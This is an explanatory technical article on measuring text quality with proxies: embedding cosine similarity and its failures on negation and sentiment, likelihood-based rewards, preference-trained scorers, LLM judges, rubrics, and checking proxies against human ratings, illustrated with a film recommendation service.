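The rank-based formula replaces each number in a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks. The cosine between (100, 1, 2, 3) and (90, 3, 2, 1) is above 0.999 because the large first coordinates dominate it, even though the remaining numbers run in opposite orders. The rank correlation is only 0.2, because ranking ignores how much larger the first coordinate is than the others. Parupudi's most extreme encoder was GPT-2, a language model not trained to compare texts. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, and pairs of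 random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the top ten from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other formulas' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so simply having ten fewer directions is unlikely to explain the result. Parupudi acknowledges that the top directions may carry other information too.

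Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, and most of the contrastively trained encoders were well spread. There were exceptions in both groups, so measuring an encoder's variance is safer than relying on how it was trained. The film service would do better to choose a well-spread encoder and keep cosine, because on average a better formula does not make up for a crowded encoder. Cosine's correlation with the labels averaged 0.602 on the well-spread encoders, while the crowded ones averaged about 0.38 even with the best formula for each case. Parupudi's datasets contain mostly short English texts, so these results should be checked separately on sixty-word recommendations.

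### The rescaling argument

Cosine similarity can also be arbitrary in a model that makes excellent predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines recommender models that assign a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two vectors.

Suppose two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has the vector (3, 1). The model predicts scores of 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we halve the second coordinate of every film and double that of every viewer, the films become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the viewer becomes (3, 2). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.6. If we instead double the films' second coordinate and halve the viewers', the cosine is −0.6. The same predictions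 are therefore compatible with cosines that make the films look similar, unrelated or opposed.

Whether the vectors can be rescaled freely depends on the regularization used in training, a penalty that discourages extreme values. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, rescaling changes neither the product nor the penalty, so training does not determine the scale. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a permitted rescaling under which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique, but it is still unknown whether they match what people mean by similarity.

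The proof covers only certain linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, but they don't demonstrate this. One of their remedies is to train directly on cosine similarity, which is how contrastive text encoders are commonly trained. The proof is therefore a strong reason not to reuse film vectors from the service's recommender system, but a much weaker reason not to use a text encoder. With a text encoder, the more pressing issue is which differences it learned to ignore from its training pairs.

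### Negation

Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 for similarity to the original. The encoder gte-base scored the paraphrase 0.82 against the original and the negation 0.94. Of the nine encoders shown for this example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally.

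Cao repeated the comparison across the STS-B training data, using a tool to negate one sentence in each pair and checking whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner in the dataset. When people had rated the pair's similarity below 0.2, the negation was closer in 99% of cases, averaged across encoders. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time, so the encoders placed a contradiction about as close as a rough paraphrase. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer 77% of the time, so the polar bear example is not typical of close paraphrases.

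The human rating scale helps to explain this. A rating of 0 means the sentences are on different topics, and 0.2 means they share a topic but are not equivalent. At 0.6 they are roughly equivalent, but some important information is different or missing. Sentences score higher when they share more topic and detail, and Cao points out that the scale does not treat negation separately. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" agree on everything except one important fact, so a rater could reasonably choose 0.6. An encoder can do well on such a dataset while giving "not" little weight.

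Some of the apparent insensitivity to negation comes from the way people write. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, whereas paraphrasing it replaces most of them. In Frias's material, the overlap in vocabulary (shared words as a fraction of all the words in either text) was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full rewrites. An encoder that is highly sensitive to wording will therefore score the reversal as more similar to the original, even if it is also sensitive to the change in meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally high overlap, the two strongest of nine encoder setups separated them fairly well, scoring a random paraphrase above a random reversal with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the task.

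The test had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, and several of the other setups performed close to chance on the wider set of comparisons. Still, the result suggests that some encoders do represent negation but that differences in wording outweigh it. This helps the film service little, because its outputs and the critic's texts will naturally use different words.

Further training can give negation more weight. Truong and colleagues trained the encoder MPNet to place sentences far from their negated versions and close to their hedged versions, which contain words such as "probably". The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The encoder's average on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but its score for retrieving relevant documents fell from 43 to 36. Its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to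 57.1. Developers who train an encoder this way should therefore check whether it gets worse at the task they care about.

### Do newer encoders still have the problem?

The nearest test on encoders from 2026 covers praise and criticism, not negation. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 on two collections of sentences from film reviews. Pairs of sentences with the same verdict had a higher average cosine than pairs with opposite verdicts, but only by 0.003 to 0.064. Newer and larger encoders did no better.

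The embeddings nevertheless contained the verdict. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled embeddings, identified it correctly up to 91.3% of the time. Naser Moghadasi's explanation is that the direction separating praise from criticism accounts for little of the variance (2.4% to 6.7% in the four encoders for which the paper gives figures). A probe can use that direction alone, but cosine similarity adds up every direction. The training pairs are a likely cause, since "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" share their topic and nearly all their words.

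The small differences in cosine somewhat overstate the problem. Embeddings clearly reflect topic, yet even a change of topic shifted the average cosine by only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three encoders that Naser Moghadasi tested for it. In a fairer test, Naser Moghadasi ranked the other sentences by their cosine with each review sentence and scored how consistently those with the same verdict came first. On one collection, the encoders scored between 54 and 74 out of 100, where a random order would score about 50. Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2025) had the most accurate probe but scored only 64. It averages 88.8 on ten sentence-similarity datasets in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), so a high score on a similarity benchmark does not guarantee that cosine separates praise from criticism.

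Shared wording also still causes errors in recent encoders. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether more than 25 of them placed a text closer to a correct match than to an incorrect one. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was right 74% of the time, but only 57% when the incorrect option used nearly the same words as the text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 39% to 16%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

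Two film recommendations could contain the same words but give opposite advice, as in "slow but never dull" and "dull but never slow." *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) finds that when word overlap is matched, a model must process both sentences together to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Comparing the sentences' separate embeddings is not enough. The finding covers only one style of paraphrase test, but it gives developers a reason to consider a judge that receives both texts together.

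Embedding similarity may detect negation less reliably in longer outputs. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), encoders differed sharply in how well they separated negated sentences from lightly altered ones, and the separation weakened as sentences grew longer. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a pattern like Naser Moghadasi's in models that match images with text. The word "not" shifts the text's embedding in a consistent direction, but the similarity calculation does not use that direction.

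None of these tests repeats Cao's comparison on a text encoder released in 2026, so it is uncertain how often the newest encoders score a negation as more similar to the original sentence than a paraphrase. The results on sentiment and wording give no reason to assume the fault is gone. Developers can check their own encoder by making small, known changes to the critic's texts and measuring how much the scores change.

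### Similar in what respect?

Two recommendations can describe the same film in different tones, or share a tone but describe different films, and a single similarity score doesn't separate subject from tone. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, use a dataset in which people rate the similarity of the same two sentences under different conditions, such as the colour of a dress. In one example, people gave a pair the top rating of 5 under one condition and the bottom rating of 1 under another, so a score that ignores the condition can't match both ratings.

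The film service could try to solve this by instructing an encoder to attend only to tone. Zhang and colleagues gave encoders the condition along with the sentence. Before any task-specific training, the best setting they report reached a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with human ratings. The instruction has some effect, but the service would still have to show that a score labelled "tone" measures tone.

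### Several good references

Dozens of films might suit a request, so the service could ask several critics and compare each output with all of their texts. It would then have to combine the scores, and its choice of rule can change which of two outputs ranks higher.

If two references have nothing in common, their embeddings might be *e*₁ = (1, 0) and *e*₂ = (0, 1). An output that copies the first has cosine similarities of 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.5. An output that blends the two equally has an embedding along (1, 1), so its cosine similarity with each, and therefore its mean, is 0.71. The mean ranks a blend that matches neither reference above a copy of one. Taking the maximum reverses the order, because the copy scores 1 and the blend 0.71.

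Developers sometimes average the reference embeddings into a centroid and compare each output with that. When the reference embeddings have length 1, this ranks outputs exactly as the mean cosine does. The mean cosine equals the cosine with the centroid multiplied by the centroid's length, and that length is the same for every output to a given request. In the example, the blend has a cosine of 1 with the centroid, and the copy has a cosine of 0.71.

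If *n* references have embeddings at right angles to each other, copying one gives a mean cosine similarity of 1/*n*, and blending them equally gives 1/√*n*. With four references, the copy scores 0.25 and the blend scores 0.5. Real references for the same request will usually overlap, which narrows the difference. If two references have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the blend still scores higher, with a mean of 0.89 compared with 0.8 for the copy.

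If one critic recommends a dry French comedy and another a bleak Korean thriller, such a blend might be a paragraph about an absorbing, well-acted film with a distinctive style. Generic prose isn't guaranteed to land between the two references, but averaging favours any text that shares a little with each. This is especially awkward when the references reflect different tastes. If one viewer wants the wry paragraph and another the plain one, averaging favours a compromise that perhaps neither would choose.

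The maximum works better for a task with several acceptable answers, because an output has to match only one of them. But a single poor reference gives a high score to every output that resembles it. Adding references can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so a request with ten references tends to produce higher scores than a request with two. The service should use the same number of references for both versions on every request.

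Neither rule rewards originality. An excellent recommendation whose embedding is at right angles to both references scores 0 under the mean, the maximum and the centroid. Outputs also get no credit for improving on the critic, because an exact copy of a reference already has the highest possible cosine with it, and a better paragraph can at most match that score. Baig and colleagues suspected a similar loss of novelty when they selected TASTE's proposals by similarity.

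### What a high score does establish

A score that is high relative to a suitable baseline is good evidence that two texts share a topic and much of their content. In Cao's study, cosine similarity rose with human ratings for all the general-purpose encoders. If version B's recommendation is much closer to the critic's text for the same request than to the critic's other texts, the two texts probably discuss the same film or similar ones. That is enough to catch some serious failures, such as describing a war documentary when the user asked for a gentle comedy.

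Content can overlap and still be wrong, as when a recommendation mentions the same film, actors and plot as the critic's but gives the wrong ending. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell if one medical statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An embedding model was right 23.4% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a model trained for the task. Embedding models often treated statements with opposite meanings as similar.

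A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because Version B may have misunderstood the request or recommended a different film that the viewer would have liked just as much.

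## Other proxies: likelihood, learned scorers and rubrics

The film service needs only the critic's texts and an encoder to calculate embedding similarity. It can use other proxies if it can also read its model's token probabilities, collect viewers' choices or write down what makes a recommendation good. These proxies detect some differences that cosine similarity misses, but each has its own weakness.

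### Rewarding the probability of a reference

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token that could come next and then choosing one. Developers can also give it a finished text and read the probability it assigns to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, known as its likelihood.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, built a reward called VeriFree on this idea. The policy reads a question and writes out its reasoning. At the point where it would state its answer, the training program inserts the reference answer instead and calculates how probable the policy finds it. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and reference answer *y*\*, the reward is

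R = π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*),

where π is the probability under the policy. Reasoning scores well if it leads the policy to expect the reference. Training also pushes the policy towards the reference answer itself, but only in proportion to the reward. Suppose the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six. The policy then finds "six" improbable, so training does little to teach it to write "six" after an argument for seven.

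Zhou and colleagues developed VeriFree to train models on subjects such as law and chemistry without a second model to check the answers. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this gives the same reward on average as letting the policy answer and awarding 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but with less noise. When the reference has a probability of 0.3, the match rule awards 1 in about three attempts out of ten, whereas VeriFree awards 0.3 every time.

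VeriFree's training set had about 61,000 questions, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the largest model improved from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree, compared with 65.9% when a separate verifier model supplied the reward. The smallest model scored about the same with both methods, at 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree therefore works well for short factual answers, but the film service has nothing that short except titles, and dozens of titles might suit a request.

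Likelihood can change sharply with a single word, because the policy processes its reasoning and the reference together. If the reasoning says that a film is dull and the critic wrote "never dull", the word "never" should get a low probability. However, VeriFree scores only the reasoning and not the policy's own recommendation, on the assumption that a policy that assigns high probability to the critic's text will also write well.

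### Long and unusual references

Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the likelihood is 0.48 for a seven-token answer but 0.0002 for an 80-token recommendation (about sixty words).

Real token probabilities are lower still. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers. Under the best reward they tested, one of the models gave the reference answers an average log-probability of −0.89 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.41. At that rate, an 80-token reference has a likelihood of about 10⁻³¹. Even if one piece of reasoning is far better than another, both receive a reward near zero, so the policy has almost no signal to learn from.

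Taking the logarithm of the likelihood solves this problem because it replaces the product with a sum. If better reasoning raises the typical token probability from 0.40 to 0.41, the raw likelihood of an 80-token reference rises by about 10⁻³¹, whereas its logarithm rises by 80 × log(0.41/0.40), or about 2. But a sum over tokens gives long references more weight in training than short ones. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens corrects this.

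Neither step removes the penalty for unusual wording. If the critic calls a film "a hangover in a cathedral", the phrase will be improbable after almost any reasoning. During training, much of this penalty cancels out because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same request, all scored against the same phrase. The penalty does not cancel out if the service averages likelihoods over requests to measure a system's quality, so the system will seem better on requests for which the critic happened to write plainly.

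Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two sets of maths problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long ones. On the maths problems, raw-likelihood and log-likelihood rewards worked about as well as checking the answer. On mathematical proofs, they measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical token probability, so lower is better. Training on log-likelihood lowered one model's perplexity from 3.27 to 2.77, while training on raw likelihood left it at 3.27. On Alpaca, training on raw likelihood improved perplexity slightly for one model and worsened it for the other.

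Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference without any reasoning, also reached 2.77, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Under the log-likelihood reward, the model's reasoning had shrunk from about 226 tokens to five, which is just the formatting, so the method had turned into supervised fine-tuning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalized short reasoning, it stayed long but the results got worse. They note that another group eventually beat supervised fine-tuning with a similar reward and roughly ten times as much training, so the collapse may be avoidable. On the long answers, they also measured success by the likelihood of the references, so the study doesn't show whether readers would prefer what the trained models write.

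### Scoring the answer through shared reasoning

An exact match is too strict even for some short answers. For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?" with the reference "No", it would reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give credit for such answers without using a separate judge. The policy makes *M* attempts at reasoning, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ. For an answer *a* and reference *a*\*, the reward is

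R = Σ π(*a* | *s*ⱼ) π(*a*\* | *s*ⱼ) / Σ π(*a* | *s*ⱼ),

where both sums run over the attempts. This averages the reference's probability over the attempts, giving more weight to those after which *a* was also probable. An answer scores well if it tends to follow from the same reasoning as the reference.

Suppose there are two attempts, one concluding that quantum physics is not deterministic and the other that it is, with these invented probabilities.

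| | "No" (reference) | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempt 1** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Attempt 2** | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

"It is not deterministic" scores (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.35 = 0.53. "Yes" scores (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.85 = 0.13.

Xiao and colleagues trained models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The larger model averaged 52.3% over six benchmarks with this reward, 51.8% with a separate verifier model, 49.5% with exact matching and 48.4% with VeriFree. VeriFree's last place conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' results, possibly because Zhou and colleagues kept only the shortest answers, while Xiao and colleagues mention no such filter. The reward's small lead over the verifier took more computing. With 16 attempts per question, training the smaller model took 67.4 hours, compared with 57.5 with the verifier. Using four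 attempts cut the reward's training time to 55.6 hours and kept most of the gain.

The partial credit can be misleading, because a wrong answer can earn it by being a common mistake. On a counting problem whose answer is 14, the policy earned 0.752 for answering 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost nothing for 94. Xiao and colleagues attribute the credit for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula rewards answers to which the policy assigns high probability after the same reasoning, however close the numbers are. So 13 probably scored well because the policy tends to confuse it with 14.

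This reward doesn't solve the problem of long references either. It is a weighted average of the probabilities that the reference receives, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and these probabilities are all close to zero for the critic's sixty words.

### Scorers trained on preferences

If the service has asked viewers to choose between pairs of recommendations, it can train a model to predict their choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The scorer reads a request and an output and produces a number *s*. For outputs A and B, the model assumes that

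P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B))).

If A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a viewer prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Training adjusts the scorer to make the viewers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the viewer chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the viewer chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them.

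Only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and 0 is not a neutral mark. Scorers are often trained only on choices between outputs for the same request, and this training doesn't determine how scores for different requests compare.

This kind of scorer needs no reference when it marks a new output, so it can rate a recommendation above the critic's. It can also learn to reward tone if viewers value it. Some learned scorers do use a reference, including PrefBERT, one of the rewards in Li and colleagues' training runs. The main drawback is the amount of data needed. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at thousands of labels.

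The model also assumes that a single number can describe each output's quality. If viewers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score differences add up to 2, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real viewers may not be so consistent. The scores also can't show why viewers disagree. A 60–40 split produces a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whether the viewers have different tastes or all slightly prefer the same text.

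Within those limits, the scorer will use any feature that helps it predict choices. If viewers in the training data tended to pick longer recommendations because these contained more detail, a longer recommendation may score higher even when the extra words add no detail.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no training data. Developers describe what makes a recommendation good and prompt a language model to score one output or choose between two. The judge processes the request and the output together, so it may detect a spoiler or a contradiction that barely changes the output's embedding.

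Asking for a mark from 1 to 10 produces many ties. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask the judge a yes-or-no question about the output and use the probabilities it assigns to the two words:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)), with *u* = (log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No)) / τ.

This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with "Yes" and "No" as the two competitors. The constant τ controls how sharply the score moves towards 0 or 1, and scores below a chosen threshold count as 0. With τ = 1, a judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. Two outputs that both receive a "Yes" can therefore get different scores.

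Shen and colleagues measured how closely several signals tracked the answer key on school maths problems, on a scale where the key scores 100. With one judge model, the yes-or-no score reached 88.0. A 1-to-10 mark reached 86.5, even though the judge had a reference response for that test, and a rubric prompt reached 74.5. These problems have right answers, so the film service can't infer from these results what a judge's 0.75 would mean for taste. That score might reflect uncertainty about the text or a prediction that some viewers will dislike it.

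Judges also have biases that have little to do with quality, such as the preference for long answers that skewed GPT-4's judgements in Li and colleagues' experiment. Pan and colleagues also list position bias, which favours text in a particular place, and self-preference, which favours the judge's own outputs.

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and in 20% of comparisons the judge picks whichever text comes first, regardless of content. If B always comes first, its win rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Shuffling the order brings this back to 50%. Running each comparison in both orders, as Tong and colleagues did, also shows how often the judge's choice changes with the order.

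Shuffling doesn't correct for a judge's bias toward length or style, because the text has the same length and style in either position. If version B's recommendations are longer, the service can check whether B still wins among pairs of similar length. To reduce self-preference, it can use a judge from a different developer than the models being tested. Even then, judges can share preferences that people don't have, as Tong and colleagues' panel may have.

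A model's win rate also depends on the judge. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write short fiction and asked three large models to compare its stories with those of the untrained version. All three preferred the trained model, but its win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. A developer who measured one version with GPT-5.2 and another with Claude 4.5 Opus could mistake this ten-point gap for a difference in quality.

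### Turning criteria into a number

A rubric breaks the judge's task into separate criteria. For the film service, it might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Output X | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film suits the viewer's mood | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The text links it to a film the viewer liked | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The text gives away no important plot turn | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The length is about sixty words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

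The judge marks each criterion 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the weights. X scores (4 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8 and Y scores (3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.6.

X wins although it spoils the film, because a weighted sum lets high scores on other criteria make up for a serious failure. If the developers swap the weights for mood and spoilers, X's score falls to 0.6 and Y's rises to 0.8. The weights are therefore part of the definition of quality, and the developers should base them on viewers' preferences. If a spoiler should rule out a recommendation, they can set the total to 0 whenever one appears.

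The marks at least show why an output lost, which a cosine similarity can't. Some systems lose this advantage by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. Motwani and colleagues describe *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 method by Gunjal and colleagues, as working this way. They used it to train the same small model as a baseline for their own method, and the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained version on a fiction benchmark. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, training with a fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3%. Rubrics written for each question raised the gain to 13.5%, which suggests that general criteria miss much of what matters in a particular case. These figures may understate the method's performance, because they come from the developers of a competing method and the original design often uses a stronger judge than the model in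 training.

Motwani and colleagues' own method differs by comparing outputs instead of marking them one by one, and by adding the criteria one at a time. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and a story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats, as judged by a frozen copy of the untrained model. The newest criterion receives half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

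This method won 73.9% of comparisons on the fiction benchmark. Most of the advantage came from comparing outputs. Comparisons with a fixed rubric won 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually but marking each story separately won only 55.7%. On HealthBench, marking answers separately produced a gain of 13.4%, nearly as much as the 14.6% from comparing them. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to their criteria. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but can't easily mark the clarity of a plot consistently. On that reasoning, the film service should ask the judge to mark each recommendation for spoilers and length, but to compare recommendations for wit.

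Comparisons also have drawbacks. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt. The score also depends on the other outputs in the group, so a mediocre recommendation can score 1 if the other seven are worse.

Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of responses without knowing which side showed the trained model's text. The annotators preferred the trained model's response 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This agreement makes their preferences much stronger evidence than the model judges' win rates, although the annotators did not assess the *Rubrics as Rewards* baseline.

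A text can meet every criterion and still be dull. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. A single judge's rubric scores and overall preferences can also conflict. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories over the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons, yet gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 against 40.8). The service should therefore ask some viewers which recommendation they prefer overall, as well as collecting marks for each criterion, and check whether the marks predict the preference.

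### Fitting a combination to a few judgements

If the service has only a few dozen ratings from viewers and doesn't know which criteria matter, AutoMetrics, Ryan and colleagues' system, can search for a useful combination of metrics. A language model reads the task description and some rated outputs, then writes 17 candidate metrics, most of them single criteria or rubrics for a judge. The system adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics and keeps the 30 that seem most relevant. It then fits a regression that weights the metrics so that their combined score follows the human ratings. Finally, it keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and refits the regression.

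Ryan and colleagues evaluate the result with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of output pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.38 means the two orders match on 69% of pairs.

AutoMetrics reports correlations up to 33.4% higher than a prompted judge's, using fewer than 100 human ratings. The paper ties that figure to a set of 100 product descriptions, but its results there, 0.382 ± 0.05 for AutoMetrics and 0.272 ± 0.13 for the judge, give a gain of about 40%. Either way, the advantage is uncertain because the two ranges overlap.

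Fitting many metrics to few ratings risks fitting noise. Suppose the service tries 30 metrics that are unrelated to quality and independent of one another. With 40 ratings, the strongest Pearson correlation between a metric and the ratings will typically be about 0.36, positive or negative, by chance alone. With 80 ratings, this falls to about 0.25. A regression that picks the metrics with the strongest relationships will tend to pick ones that correlated by chance, and these won't predict ratings of new outputs.

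Ryan and colleagues' results show signs of this. On travel plans, with 37 training examples, AutoMetrics reached 0.365 with one model as the judge but averaged −0.034 over five runs with another. A plain prompted judge using that second model scored 0.199. In tests on three larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings and varied widely between runs below that. AutoMetrics therefore ignores the bank of existing metrics when it has fewer than 80 ratings, so that fewer metrics can match the ratings by chance. Ryan and colleagues also advise inspecting the chosen metrics for spurious ones.

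Ryan and colleagues also used the fitted metrics to improve an airline-service agent by rewriting its instructions instead of training its weights. The agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the system used the true outcomes. The task has an answer key and the test covered only 25 cases, so this is weak evidence about taste. The metrics were fitted to 200 recorded attempts at only 25 different tasks, and the researchers caution that metrics fitted to such data can overfit to those tasks. The system discarded two of the five selected metrics, which had negative weights.

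The service can protect itself by setting aside some ratings before the search begins and using them only to check the final combination. It should also refit the metrics whenever it changes the judge model, because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model worked less well with another.

### Matching the proxy to the data

| What is available | Proxy to try | What it adds to embedding similarity | Main fault |
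|---|---|---|---|
| References a few words long | Reference likelihood, or Conditional Expectation Reward if several wordings are correct | A single word can change the score | Rewards depend on what the policy already finds probable |
| Long references | Embedding similarity for topic, plus a judge that reads both texts | The judge may catch negations and contradictions | An output that differs from the reference for good reasons may lose marks |
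| Thousands of preference pairs | Learned scorer | It can learn tone and rate an output above the reference | It also rewards features that merely accompany preferred texts, such as length |
| Written criteria | Rubric, with marks for checkable criteria and comparisons for the rest | The marks show which criterion an output failed | The total can hide a serious failure or miss the overall effect |
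| About 80 to 100 human ratings | Combined metrics, checked on ratings set aside in advance | It can find criteria that nobody wrote down | It can fit noise |
| Only a task description | Prompted judge, with the order shuffled | It reads the request and the output together | It may favour long texts or its own style |

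## Testing a proxy against human judgement

The film service now has viewers' judgements and several proxies, but no evidence that any of the proxies agrees with its viewers. The developers can get that evidence in four steps. They set aside some judged recommendations, measure how well a proxy agrees with viewers on them, check whether a simple rule such as preferring the longer text agrees just as well, and then use the proxy to score recommendations they have deliberately made worse.

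### Holding items out

The items set aside must play no part in building or choosing the proxy. Dividing the items by request is safer than dividing them by output, because two recommendations for the same request share a critic's text and often a film, so a scorer trained on one has already been trained on part of the other. To claim that a learned scorer works for new viewers, the service must also hold out some viewers.

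When the developers compare several proxies on the same pairs, the best score is partly luck, so they need fresh pairs for the final check. They should also set a pass mark before seeing any results. With 100 pairs, an agreement of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a pass mark chosen afterwards can easily turn a mediocre result into a success.

### Why pooled correlation misleads

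Evaluators often summarise agreement by correlating proxy scores with human scores over all the test outputs at once. Suppose versions A and B each answer two requests and receive these invented scores.

| Request | Version | Proxy score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | 5 |
| 1 | B | 0.92 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 0.70 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 0.72 | 2 |

The proxy scores have a mean of 0.81 and the human scores a mean of 3.5. For each output, we multiply its two deviations from these means, and the four products add up to 0.38. The squared deviations add up to 0.0404 for the proxy and 5 for the viewers, so Pearson's correlation is

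0.38 / √(0.0404 × 5) ≈ 0.85.

Most people would call that strong agreement. Yet on both requests, the proxy gives the higher score to the text that viewers liked less.

The correlation is high because both scores are higher for request 1 than for request 2. This can easily happen in practice. A request for a well-known comedy may be easy to answer well, and the critic may describe such films in phrases that almost any output will share. In the example, the proxy scores differ ten times as much between requests as between versions, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between requests. Subtracting each request's mean from both scores removes those differences. The remaining proxy scores are −0.01 for A and 0.01 for B, the remaining human scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the correlation is −1.

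### Between requests, within a request, between systems

The kind of agreement needed between the proxy and viewers depends on how the developers plan to use the proxy. If they want to find requests that the service handles badly, the proxy and viewers need to agree on the differences between requests. In the example, request 1 averages 0.91 on the proxy and 4.5 with viewers, while request 2 averages 0.71 and 2.5, so the proxy correctly identifies request 2 as the weak one.

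A proxy used to pick the best of several candidate texts for one viewer, or to reward a policy by comparing its attempts at the same request, needs to agree with viewers within a request. The simplest measure is the share of same-request pairs on which the proxy and the viewers favour the same text. *HATS* (2026), a dataset for testing speech-recognition metrics, uses this measure. People chose the better of two transcriptions of an utterance, and the researchers counted how often a metric favoured the same one. Participants could not declare a tie, so some choices were random, and the researchers therefore also filtered the data by consensus. At least 70% of participants agreed on 819 of the 1,000 utterances, but all of them agreed on only 371. Like TASTE's filter, this one removes close calls along with random choices.

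*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a paper on machine translation, lists three criteria for a measure of agreement. It should be easy to interpret, separate good metrics from bad ones and rank them stably. Pairwise accuracy within a request is easy to interpret, because 65% means that the proxy and the viewers favoured the same text in 65 out of 100 pairs.

To compare versions, the developers need agreement between systems, which they measure using each version's average scores. Version A averages 0.80 on the proxy and 4 with viewers, while version B averages 0.82 and 3. If the service relied on the proxy, it would adopt version B, which viewers rated lower.

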